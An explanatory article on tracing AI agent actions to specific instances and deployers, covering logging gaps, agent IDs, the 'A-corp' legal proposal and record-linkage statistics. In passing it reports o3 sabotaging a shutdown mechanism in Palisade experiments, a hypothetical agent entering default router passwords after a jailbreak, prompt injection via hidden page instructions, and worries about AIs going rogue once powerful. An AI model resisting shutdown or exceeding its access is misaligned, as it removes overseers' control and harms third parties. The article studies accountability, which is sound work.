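# Attributing Actions to Specific AI Agent Instances Across Platforms and Logs

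## What it takes to trace an action back to an agent and its deployer

Agent attribution means identifying which AI agent carried out an observed action and who deployed that agent. An agent here is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or websites. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents identifying an agent's deployer from a single observed interaction as a new security problem. Much of the evidence already exists in logs that separate companies keep for their own purposes, but usually no shared key connects an entry in one log to an entry in another.

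### A purchase and an email

Ana buys equipment for a bakery. A dough mixer's motor has failed, so she types the part number into an agent program on her computer and tells it to order the cheapest replacement. The program searches three online shops, places an order at the third, and emails the second to ask whether it will match the price.

In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean any of several things here. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and screenshots and produces the next step. A *model vendor* hosts the model and logs each call to it against a customer's account. The *agent* is the model together with the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop: the model plans, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model. The *instance* is the one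 run that Ana started that afternoon, with its own instructions and history. Thousands of other customers may be using the same model at that moment, in separate instances. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one chat session with one user. That definition works well enough for buying a motor but fits longer-lived agents less well.

Ana is the *deployer*, the person who started the agent and holds the vendor account. The bakery is the *principal*, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. The shops and the email provider are *services*, each with its own log. Usage varies between papers. Chocron's team calls Ana's role the "operator", while Chan's team uses "deployer" for the company that serves an AI system to its users.

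If Ana had used a shopping company's ready-made assistant, that company might hold the vendor account, and Ana would appear only in its customer file. Many products place a company between the user and the vendor in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public information about 30 agent products, found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and that few developers outside the frontier AI companies and China run their own models.

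### Three links, and how each one breaks

Suppose the agent misreads the page and orders forty motors. To find out who is responsible for the order, the shop has to connect the order to one agent instance, the instance to an account at a model vendor, and the account to a legal person. Any of these steps can fail even if the other two succeed.

The shop can't trace an action to a specific agent instance if Ana was also browsing the site herself, on the same computer and under the same login. The shop has her name, but its log doesn't show whether she or the agent pressed the button or, if she had two agents running, which one did. Delegation between agents causes a similar problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B. The log records B's call to an outside service but doesn't mention A, so an investigator can see which agent made the call but not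 which one began the task.

In other cases, it is clear which instance acted but not which account it ran under. A shop can often follow one visitor from the first click to the checkout without finding anything that identifies a vendor, let alone an account. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was in this position in July 2026 while it reconstructed an intruding agent's actions, before its investigation and a separate one at OpenAI connected. If a deployer runs the model on its own hardware, there is no vendor account to find. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their scope.

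Tracing an action also requires linking the account to a person. The vendor may find the right session and account, but only a disposable email address for the account holder. The account's key may also have been stolen from Ana, or be shared by six people at the bakery.

Even an unbroken chain does not establish who is to blame. The agent might have ordered forty motors because of hidden instructions on a shop's page. Chocron and colleagues write that in such a case the account remains responsible for the session, but the outside attacker is the immediate cause of the harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organisation that deployed it.

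How much of the chain someone needs to trace depends on their purpose. If a misconfigured price-checking agent is overloading a company's servers, the company mainly wants it to stop. The first two links are enough for that, because the vendor can throttle or suspend the account without learning anyone's name. Blocking repeat abuse takes more, because a banned deployer can open a second account. A customer who wants money back needs a legal person to claim it from. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), incident investigators have to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. They will often want the instance's history too, because an injected instruction would appear there.

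### Who holds which record

In Ana's case the evidence divides roughly like this:

| Party | What its records can hold | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each shop | Pages requested, order, customer login, network address, browser details, times | The model vendor, the vendor account, the visits to the other two shops |
| Email provider | Mailbox, recipient, text of the message, time | The visits and the order |
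| Model vendor | Text and screenshots sent to the model, its replies, session, account, times | What the agent software did with the replies |
| Ana | Her instructions, the tools she connected, the program's own history if it saved one | What other people sent to the shops from her network or under her login |

A service can collect a lot of data about its visitors. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that logged each visitor's network address, the timing of requests, the settings the browser offered when it opened an encrypted connection, and every click, scroll and mouse movement. These data describe the visitor's behaviour and equipment, but they don't include the account that paid for the model.

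The vendor has the opposite problem. Its log may contain a reply that amounts to "press the order button", but the vendor cannot see whether the software on Ana's computer pressed it. It also can't easily find the right reply when the shop complains. If the vendor answers 2,000 calls a second, and the two companies' clocks agree to within five seconds either way, 20,000 calls fit the time of the order. The shop would also have to know which vendor to ask. Chocron and colleagues call this division the "observability gap". Their account of the vendor's side assumes that it keeps a log of inputs and outputs tied to accounts for some limited period, and the gap becomes permanent when that period ends.

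Ana can supply more of the chain than anyone else, since she knows her own name, her account and what she asked for. But the shop has to find her before it can ask her. She may have saved nothing, and if the forty motors lead to a dispute, she has a reason to edit anything she did save. Her records also can't show that a disputed order came from her agent rather than from someone else with her password.

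This kind of layout was central to a recent court case. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for the user, and alleged that the assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The user's instructions also go to Perplexity when the task requires it (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own browser, under the customer's own login, while the exchange that produced each click passes through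 Perplexity.

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only two anti-hacking statutes at a preliminary stage, and Cooley notes that the outcome could differ for an AI company whose own servers contacted the website. The route the data take can therefore affect who the law treats as the actor, as well as who holds the evidence.

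The gap is smaller where one company hosts both the model and the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual browser on a hosted machine. OpenAI could therefore log the agent's clicks alongside the model calls, but a shop the agent visits still has only its own records.

Tracing is still possible despite these difficulties. Investigators already combine platform records, payment trails and legal process to identify human attackers, who leave the same scattered evidence, and Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods are sufficient for individual incidents. They worry about volume, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. They compare the problem to reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 while the US agency that processes them fell behind. The warning is reasonable,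 but the comparison doesn't measure how many agent incidents have gone untraced.

### Why detection and watermarks stop short

Detecting that a visitor is an AI is one of two better-known techniques that might seem to close the gap. Kang and colleagues gave six agent products, human volunteers and three conventional web crawlers the same tasks on their test site. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel, and another had a quiz whose hidden labels did not match the visible answers. A simple classifier told all the visitor types apart with 100% accuracy. Claude's and Gemini's agents looked almost identical at the network level but were identifiable by their mouse movements and keystrokes.

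That is a strong result, but it covers one site and products the classifier had already seen. The classifier also identifies only the product. It would give the same answer for everyone who uses the same product as Ana, so a shop could learn that the order for forty motors came from, say, a Claude agent and be no closer to identifying the bakery. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, reveal even less. Chan and colleagues point out that they are meant to detect non-humans, not to identify them.

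Watermarking, the other technique, slightly biases a model's choice of words so that a detector can later find a statistical trace in the text. At best, the trace identifies the model that wrote the text, but all of the vendor's customers share that model. Model fingerprinting, which recognises a model from its responses to chosen questions or from a signal planted in its weights, has the same limit. Bengio and colleagues add that fairly simple processing can remove or forge watermarks. Watermarking also doesn't work for actions that produce no text, such as clicking an order button, and of the things Ana's agent did, only the email contains enough text to carry a watermark.

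Chan and colleagues note that a watermark could carry an identifier for a particular agent instance. That would be a different use of a watermark, and someone would have to issue the identifier and keep a record of what it refers to.

### Inferring a link or declaring it

That leaves two general strategies. The first is to infer the link afterwards from ordinary records. The third shop's log shows an order for a certain part number at a certain minute, and the vendor's log shows a session that includes that part number and that shop's page at about the same time. Each match makes it more likely that the two entries belong together. This approach needs no cooperation from the agent or its deployer, and it can work on events that nobody planned to trace. But it yields only a probability, and it requires companies to compare logs that also record many other people's activity.

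The second strategy is to make the agent carry a record of the link. Chan and colleagues propose an ID that contains a unique string for the instance and other information, such as who serves the system or what incidents it has been involved in. A shop that received this ID could quote it in a complaint. Whether the string can be trusted depends on who issued it and whether someone else could copy it. Chocron and colleagues use a less cooperative method, planting a marker in something the agent will read so that the vendor can later find it in its own logs.

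AI agents still rarely identify themselves. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and a range of IP addresses that websites could use to verify them, and six used names resembling an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, and its signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify which user it was acting for.

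Deployers who cannot prove their agent's name also have a good reason to leave it off, because some websites block requests that carry an agent's name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent 10,000 popular websites pairs of requests that differed only in the browser name. When the name was ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused a page that they served to the ordinary browser. The researchers also asked Anthropic's own fetcher, which sends the name Claude-User from a published address, to retrieve a sample of pages. It received 77% of the pages that had been denied to the researchers' imitation.

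Both strategies can produce two kinds of error. A *false match* joins records that belong to different agents or people. If a scraper shares Ana's office network and a shop mixes up the two, the vendor may suspend Ana for what the scraper did. A *missed match* fails to join records that belong together, so an agent banned by one shop isn't recognized at the next. With inferred links, requiring closer agreement before joining two records reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Declared links produce missed matches whenever an agent omits its identifier, and false matches whenever somebody copies it. Copying is easy, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues depended on that. Their requests came from a university campus but carried the name ChatGPT-User, so any log that identifies visitors by that name alone now attributes those visits to OpenAI.

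## What counts as one agent

Recognising a false match requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. That boundary seems clear for Ana's shopping agent because it ran once, for one afternoon, on one task. She could instead leave an agent running all year, copy it before the Christmas rush and let it hand small jobs to helper agents. If an unwanted order then turned up in November, there would be several defensible answers to the question of which agent placed it.

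### The session as a unit

An instance is roughly one chat session, but Chan and colleagues define it more exactly as an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account when it produces its next reply. If the user regenerates a reply, a new instance begins, because the conversation can now continue from either version, and what happens in one need not affect the other.

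An identifier should lead to information that helps explain what a particular agent did. If Ana's agent misread a page an hour ago, that may explain its next mistake, while another user's session with the same model normally would not.

The short definition doesn't cover memory that outlasts a session, so the paper's appendix gives a more general one: an instance is a creation event, when a system is loaded for an initial user, plus the interaction history that follows. The "user" can be a person, a group or another piece of software. An agent can therefore remain one instance even when its first month of work no longer fits in the context window.

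Chan and colleagues state several limits. Two instances running on the same chip could interfere with each other through software errors or shortcuts in the arithmetic. The appendix does not specify how far an investigator should look for relevant history. The company that serves a system also cannot detect every new instance. A user can combine two hosted instances in her own software, or paste an old conversation into a new session, and the company may not see the connection.

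### Forks, merges and replacements

Suppose Ana's agent reads six suppliers' pages, and she then copies it, sending one copy to buy flour and the other to buy boxes. Chan and colleagues count the copies as separate instances and link both to their common ancestor. The link matters because, if one of the six pages contained a hidden instruction, the cause of a bad flour order lies in the history before the split, and the box-buying copy has the same problem.

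Not every copy shares a past in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about identifying agents, notes that someone can copy only the model's weights, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation as well. If two copies that include the conversation receive the same task, their traces will be so alike that the content of a log gives almost no evidence of which one acted.

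Ana's agent and her business partner's agent could also pool their memories to form a third. Chan and colleagues treat a merged agent like this as new, because the original two could keep running alongside it. That reason no longer applies if the partners shut down the originals right away, and calling the merged agent a continuation of both would then be just as sensible. The choice matters little if the merged agent's ID links to both originals. The appendix points out that once a forked agent's ID links to its ancestors, it makes no difference whether the shared history counts as part of the new instance. This may be the appendix's most useful point, because it means that good records can make it unnecessary to agree on a definition.

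A helper that runs for four seconds to compare two prices is also an instance. It has its own context window, and its initial user is the agent that started it, but it is hard to track. After a workshop on infrastructure for agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) called for ID protocols that can track an agent's genealogy and that work for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years. But if Ana's own software starts the helper, the vendor receives just another call on Ana's account and may be unable to tell the helper from the main agent.

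An agent can also continue after its model is replaced. If Ana's agent starts in January and moves to a newer model in June, its interaction history is unbroken. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. In June, the system part would change with the model, but the instance part would stay the same. Arbel and colleagues compare such cases to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank, and conclude that psychological continuity alone doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive. An investigator can often avoid this question if the log records the date of the switch, by attributing a bad order in May to the old model and one in July to the new model. Chan and colleagues suggest that future identifiers could refer to an instance during a specified period, which would suit this case well.

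The definition is hardest to apply when agents share memory. For example, two agents with separate context windows might read and write the same file of notes. The first writes that the owner always wants forty of everything, and a week later the second orders forty motors. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, these are two instances and the second placed the order, but its own history doesn't explain why. The definition assumes that instances are causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, and these two constantly affect each other through the file. Treating them as one agent would hide which of them wrote the note. It seems better to keep them separate and record the author of every entry in the file.

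### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the question with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, while Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents visit. The home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, after some AI entered their default passwords. According to the records, an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwens stopped existing months ago.

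*Thin* identity ties each AI action to a human principal. Here that means finding out who was instructing build 3847.20b. The name suggests Anthropic, which makes Claude, but a user's malice or mistake is a more likely cause. In one scenario, someone has jailbroken GPT-7 to build a botnet, and its Qwen helpers have lured an innocent Claude into a trap. Arbel and colleagues expect people to obscure their links to agents' actions even when they mean no harm, because they risk liability for those actions.

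*Thick* identity means attributing actions to lasting AI entities, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. The original Claude and its seventeen copies might be eighteen agents or one. A Qwen that only served the Claudes' purposes might belong with them, although a different company made it. An agent under this definition can therefore span many sessions and several models.

Most people with a complaint want thin identity. The argument that law needs both runs as follows:

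1. A court can hold a human responsible for an agent's action only after someone has connected the two.
2. Holding humans responsible won't prevent enough harm. Some principals are abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even careful ones cannot foresee or supervise every decision without losing the benefit of delegation.
3. Agents make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that don't exactly match those of their developers or users.
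4. A goal-directed system changes course when the costs of its options change, so legal penalties can influence it whether or not it is conscious.
5. A penalty deters only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the act.

For the second premise, Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system in which only Wal-Mart can be held liable when one of its employees murders several people. For the fifth, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as either prospers, punishing one achieves nothing, so the law should treat the pair as a single agent.

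The first and fifth premises are hard to dispute. The argument relies heavily on the fourth, which has less support. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already work around obstacles during a task, and they offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But a fine in March does not affect a new session in April unless information about the fine reaches that session through its instructions, its memory or further training. Arbel and colleagues accept that an agent has to learn of a penalty while it is operating, which is a demanding condition for a helper that runs for four seconds.

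There is also little evidence about which unit a model's goals attach to. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments at Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt for many other reasons.

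### A company run by AIs

Since nobody can reliably read an agent's goals, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that is supposed to sort agents without relying on their goals. Identifiable humans own an A-corp and AIs run it. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An A-corp's owner would give its AI manager a private key, a secret for signing actions in a way others can verify. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid signature. The manager could issue tokens with narrower permissions to other agents. One copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A national registry would store each A-corp's owner and public keys, so a shop could check a signature in a fraction of a second. After an incident,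 an investigator would trace the token back to the manager's key, the A-corp and its human owner, without having to decide how many copies of Claude took part.

The A-corp could not defend itself by claiming that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as separate. Owners would normally risk only their stake, but courts could reach their personal assets if the owners had underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own or used it to conceal fraud.

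This works where the other party requires a signature. The routers in the home-network story accepted default passwords and would probably not have required a corporate certificate. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary adoption would fail between strangers, with deceptive agents, and with businesses that prefer not to know. They would eventually require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them. That would cover a lot of commerce, but intruders would still look for systems that don't check credentials.

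The proposal is also unclear about whether the owner's identity would be private. It calls for public records of ownership, but it compares the credential to a credit card, and a bank keeps a cardholder's identity private unless legally compelled to disclose it.

The A-corp is meant to establish thick identity through property. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals may lose everything and would have no legal remedy. It will therefore share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goals, and give others narrow tasks. Managers that judge badly will run out of resources, and their A-corps will fail. Arbel and colleagues argue that the surviving A-corps will be those that act as coherent agents.

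Human firms show something like this pattern, but for AIs it remains a prediction. It also depends on the AIs being able to spend the company's assets on their own goals, but the human owner can withdraw those assets at any time. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that an owner might let successful AI managers use some of the assets as a kind of salary.

Arbel and colleagues reply to readers who think this treats software as a person that they mean only observable behaviour. They say an agent acts in ways that tend to bring about certain results, and that this is enough to predict it. A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful. They answer that courts could see and confiscate the A-corp's property, that a lawful route to resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to resist a rogue, but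 they don't claim that this solves the problem. They also respond to the objection that A-corps could gradually take over the economy, saying that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case and that voters could tax and restrict A-corps. This last answer is the weakest, since it assumes that people keep their political power after losing much of their economic power.

Hadfield and colleagues question whether agents need legal personhood. They write that existing tort, property and company law might provide enough accountability, and that a new legal person could become a way to offload liability. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whose work Arbel and colleagues discuss, goes further, arguing for a ban on algorithms running businesses on the ground that criminals would benefit most from allowing it.

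### The bills in Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's government has sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents or robots. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company could sign contracts and hold assets. It would not need human shareholders, but a human would still have to answer for its debts. Hadfield and colleagues call this an A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues insist on human owners. Under the Argentine bill, an investigator might have to trace an action to the person who answers for the company's debts instead of to an owner.

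The provisions are part of a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. At a Senate committee hearing in June, they drew objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Later that month the government decided to amend the bill, which was still before the Senate. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) identified the automated companies as the main subject of the changes.

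Delaware is at an earlier stage. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing it. The draft names no sponsor and would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass. Hadfield and colleagues write that Delaware "introduced" the proposal in July, but Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported on 30 June that legislators would probably not take up a bill until 2027.

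In July, Fortune (2026) published a commentary by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Their argument, which is close to the one for thin identity, is that a legal form provides a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from, and makes an agent's conduct traceable. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, would run the programme, and that Nay founded the firm building it.

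### Choosing the unit

Which unit to use depends on what someone wants to do about the forty motors.

To find out why the agent placed the order, an investigator needs to examine the session, which Chan and colleagues call an instance, and its links to ancestors, helpers and shared memory. Searching everything Ana's account did that year would mostly turn up flour orders for other people.

The session is too small a unit for stopping the agent. Ending one session leaves any copies running, and Ana's software can start another within seconds. The right unit is the deployment, meaning everything that runs from one set-up, including copies, helpers and scheduled restarts, plus the credentials they use. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that malfunctions on many websites at once. Each site can revoke its own access token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If the sites report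 the same ID, the company running the agent can investigate and shut it down.

A session has no assets to pay compensation with, so attribution naturally starts with the deployer, who usually stays the same while agents fork, merge and change models. An A-corp would place a company with its own assets between the agents and its human owners, but the agents' actions would still be traceable to those owners.

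If the fault lies in the model itself, Ana hardly matters, because every customer using the same version is at risk. If that version regularly misreads quantity boxes, for example, the vendor has to fix or withdraw it for all of them. The system part of Chan and colleagues' identifier would show which agents depend on that version. Chan and colleagues would also link each fine-tuned system to the one it came from, so a recall could reach the versions that customers had adapted.

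## How match weights turn agreement into evidence

Once investigators have decided which unit to look for, they still have to find it in the logs. The shop has an entry for Ana's forty motors, the model vendor has perhaps a million sessions from the same day, and the two sets of records share no key. Statisticians call this problem record linkage and have worked on it since the 1940s. Nearly all their evidence comes from records about people, so the probabilities for agents below are invented for illustration.

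*Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, 1959) described how a computer matched births in British Columbia to the parents' marriages, using files of 34,138 births and 114,471 marriages. About a tenth of the true pairs disagreed on at least one of six main items, such as a surname or an initial, so a rule that required exact agreement on all six would have missed them.

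The computer gave more weight to agreements that were unlikely to arise by chance. If two records agreed that the husband was born in Switzerland and the wife in New Zealand, that counted far more than if they agreed that both were born in British Columbia. The method found about 98.3% of the true links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false.

Fellegi and Sunter turned this approach into a general theory in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and it is still widely used. Schnell and Weiand, who simulated linking Germany's population registers in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), write that the model still generally performs best in comparisons of methods.

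### From agreement to a weight

To compare the shop's entry with one vendor session, an investigator checks whether each field found in both logs agrees. Fellegi and Sunter call the result a *comparison vector*. If the time and the network range agree but the client string (a program's self-reported name and version) doesn't, the vector is (1, 1, 0). The vector can also record finer detail, such as "the strings agree and are rare".

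Each field needs two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong together.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees when they don't.

*Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers et al., 2015) describes m as a measure of data quality and u as chance agreement. A badly set clock lowers m for the time field. A client string that a fifth of all sessions share has a u of about 0.2, no matter how accurately both companies record it.

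The match weight compares the two probabilities:

weight if the field agrees = log2(m / u)

weight if it disagrees = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

A weight of 1 doubles the odds of a match, and a weight of 10 multiplies them by about 1,000. If the fields are independent of one another, both among true matches and among non-matches, their weights add up. The total then adjusts the odds that held before anyone compared the records:

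posterior odds = prior odds × (m1 / u1) × (m2 / u2) × …

Values of the same field can have different weights. For birthplaces and initials, Newcombe and colleagues approximated the weight of a value that appears in a fraction p of records as log2(1/p), an approximation that holds if true pairs almost always agree. A client string found in one session in a thousand therefore counts for about ten bits, and one found in half of all sessions counts for one bit.

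### One order and a million sessions

Suppose that one of the vendor's 1,000,000 sessions produced the order, and that the fields behave like this:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Network range | 0.9 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Client string | 0.9 | 0.2 | +2.2 | −3.0 |
| Rare shared string | 0.8 | 0.00001 | +16.3 | −2.3 |

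The investigator finds a session that agrees on time, network range and client string. The likelihood ratio is 950 × 18 × 4.5 = 76,950. The prior odds for any one session were 1 to 999,999, so even this large ratio gives posterior odds of only about 0.077 to 1. The probability that this session placed the order is about 7%.

The result is less surprising given the number of candidates. The three u values multiply to 0.00001, so about ten of the 999,999 unrelated sessions will agree on all three fields by chance. The right session will agree on all three with probability 0.77. A session that agrees on all three is therefore much more likely to be an unrelated session than the right one.

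Suppose the order also contains an unusual delivery note that appears in the session's text. Because the note is rare, this match multiplies the odds by 80,000 and raises the probability to about 99.98%. The probability would still be about 97% if the network range had disagreed, for instance because Ana's program reached the shop through a different connection.

These figures assume the shop has asked the right vendor. If there is only an even chance of that, the three-field probability drops from 7% to below 4%, while the four-field figure hardly changes. The size of the file matters for the same reason. Newcombe and colleagues warned that spurious links would grow in proportion to the number of marriage records the computer compared with each birth record.

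An investigator can also use the same evidence twice without noticing. If the vendor hands over only the thousand or so sessions that fit the time of the order, the prior odds become about 1 to 1,000, which already takes the time field into account. Anyone who counts that field again will get a probability of almost 99% for a session when the correct figure is 7%.

### Two thresholds and a review band

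Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions. Pairs whose weight exceeds an upper threshold become links, and pairs below a lower threshold become non-links. Pairs in between are possible links, which a person reviews. In the example, the ten or eleven sessions that agree on the three ordinary fields might be possible links. A reviewer at the vendor could open them and see which one mentions a dough mixer.

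The user limits how often the rule may link a pair that doesn't match and how often it may reject a pair that does. The theory's main theorem is that, of all the rules that respect both limits, the one that ranks comparison vectors by m/u and cuts the ranking at two points leaves the fewest pairs for review.

Linking every pair with a given comparison vector adds false links in proportion to that vector's u and true links in proportion to its m. If false links are limited, linking pairs in descending order of m/u until the limit is reached therefore captures the most true links. The same argument, applied from the bottom of the ranking, gives the lower threshold.

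The theorem establishes optimality only for a given choice of fields, and it requires the true values of m and u, a requirement that Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, emphasises. Its error limits apply to each comparison, not to each link. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their proof does not use the prior probability of a match.

This matters a great deal when matches are rare. A rule that links whenever time, network range and client string all agree will falsely link one non-matching pair in 100,000. That rate would satisfy a strict limit, yet about 93% of the rule's links in the example would be wrong. Anyone acting on a link needs the posterior probability, and the right thresholds depend on how harmful each kind of error would be.

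### Fifty identical copies

Suppose the order came from a wholesaler that runs 50 identical copies of one purchasing agent. All 50 sessions were active at the time and share the network range, the client string and the rare string. The formula above gives each copy a 99.98% probability of having placed the order. These probabilities add up to almost 50, even though only one copy placed it.

The standard model scores each pair of records without considering the other pairs. As a result, it often gives mutually exclusive matches probabilities that sum to more than one, according to *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020).

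If exactly one session produced the order, and all were equally likely beforehand, the probability for a session is its likelihood ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for all sessions. Each copy's ratio is about 6.2 billion. The other 999,950 sessions add only about a million to the sum, because an unrelated session's ratio averages one. The probability that the wholesaler is responsible is therefore above 99.999%, with 2% for each copy.

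The four fields are good at separating this deployer from others, but among the copies they are just as likely to agree for a wrong session as for the right one, so m equals u and the weight is zero. Another field that the wholesaler sets for all its agents would add nothing. Raising the probability of one copy from 2% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 930, which has to come from something that differs between copies. The shop's order number would be enough if only one session contains a screenshot of the confirmation page.

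A 2% probability per copy doesn't prevent a vendor from suspending the account, but it is too low for an investigator to identify which copy read a malicious page.

Twins pose a milder version of the problem in population records, since their first names differ. Schnell and Weiand simulated multiple births in detail because such siblings share so many characteristics.

Some linkage programs impose a one-to-one rule after scoring. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes how Matthew Jaro did this for a 1985 test census in Tampa, Florida, where each census record could match at most one record in a follow-up survey. Jaro selected the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total weight, then applied the threshold. If 50 copies tied, this procedure would pick one arbitrarily and report it with a very high weight. Newer models apply the one-to-one rule when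 calculating probabilities, so the probabilities of a record's possible matches sum to at most one and the tie stays visible.

A strict one-to-one rule would also be wrong for many agent logs, because an agent can place several orders in one session. Each order should still link to only one session.

### Learning m and u without known matches

Estimating u is fairly easy. Two records picked at random almost never belong together, so the rate at which random pairs agree on a field is close to u. Estimating m is harder because it requires knowing which pairs are true matches, and that is what the linkage is trying to determine.

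One way to estimate m is to find a subset of records with a reliable key. Sayers and colleagues describe a study that treated hospital records sharing a patient number as true matches, then measured how often their other fields agreed. A vendor and a shop could create such a subset by running test agents and recording which session placed each order. The test agents might have steadier clocks and connections than other people's agents, which would make the estimate of m too high.

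Fellegi and Sunter showed that known matches aren't strictly necessary. With three independent fields, an analyst can directly count how often each field agrees, how often each pair of fields agrees, and how often all three agree. These seven counts give seven equations, which can be solved for the seven unknowns, namely the three m values, the three u values and the number of true matches.

Winkler and Jaro later proposed the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which copes with more fields. It works as follows:

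1. Guess values for m, u and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
3. Re-estimate m, u and the match share, counting a pair with a probability of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a match and three-tenths of a non-match.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values settle.

The algorithm can separate the two groups because true matches tend to agree on many fields at once, which unrelated pairs rarely do by chance.

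EM is less reliable when matches are very rare. Practitioners used to believe that it would fail if matches made up less than about 5% of pairs, and in the agent example only one pair in a million is a match. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) tested this in simulations of two registers, each covering the same 32,000 people. Estimation worked with one match per 32,000 pairs, provided that the analyst already knew the match share and the fields were independent. Current practice is similar. *Training rationale*, published by MoJ Analytical Services for its widely used linkage program Splink, recommends estimating u and the match share directly and using EM only for m.

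The companies can't estimate any of these values from a single disputed order. They would need to compare many past orders and sessions before the dispute arose.

### Fields that agree for the same reason

Adding the weights assumes that, among records that don't match, agreeing by chance on one field doesn't make chance agreement on another more likely. This assumption often fails even for records about people. Sayers and colleagues give the example that two records with the same postcode will usually also have the same street name.

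Agents are likely to violate the assumption more severely. Most agent products rely on a few model families, and many deployers will run the same program from the same cloud provider, perhaps starting it on the hour. Two unrelated agents can share a network range, a client string, a screen size and a start time because their deployers followed the same set-up guide.

Suppose the investigator in the illustrative example adds three fields to the original three: screen size, time zone and browser version. All three come from a standard cloud set-up and agree whenever the network range does, so they add no new information and the probability should stay at 7%. But each has an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.05. If the investigator treats them as independent, agreement on each multiplies the odds by 18, and the probability rises to 99.8%.

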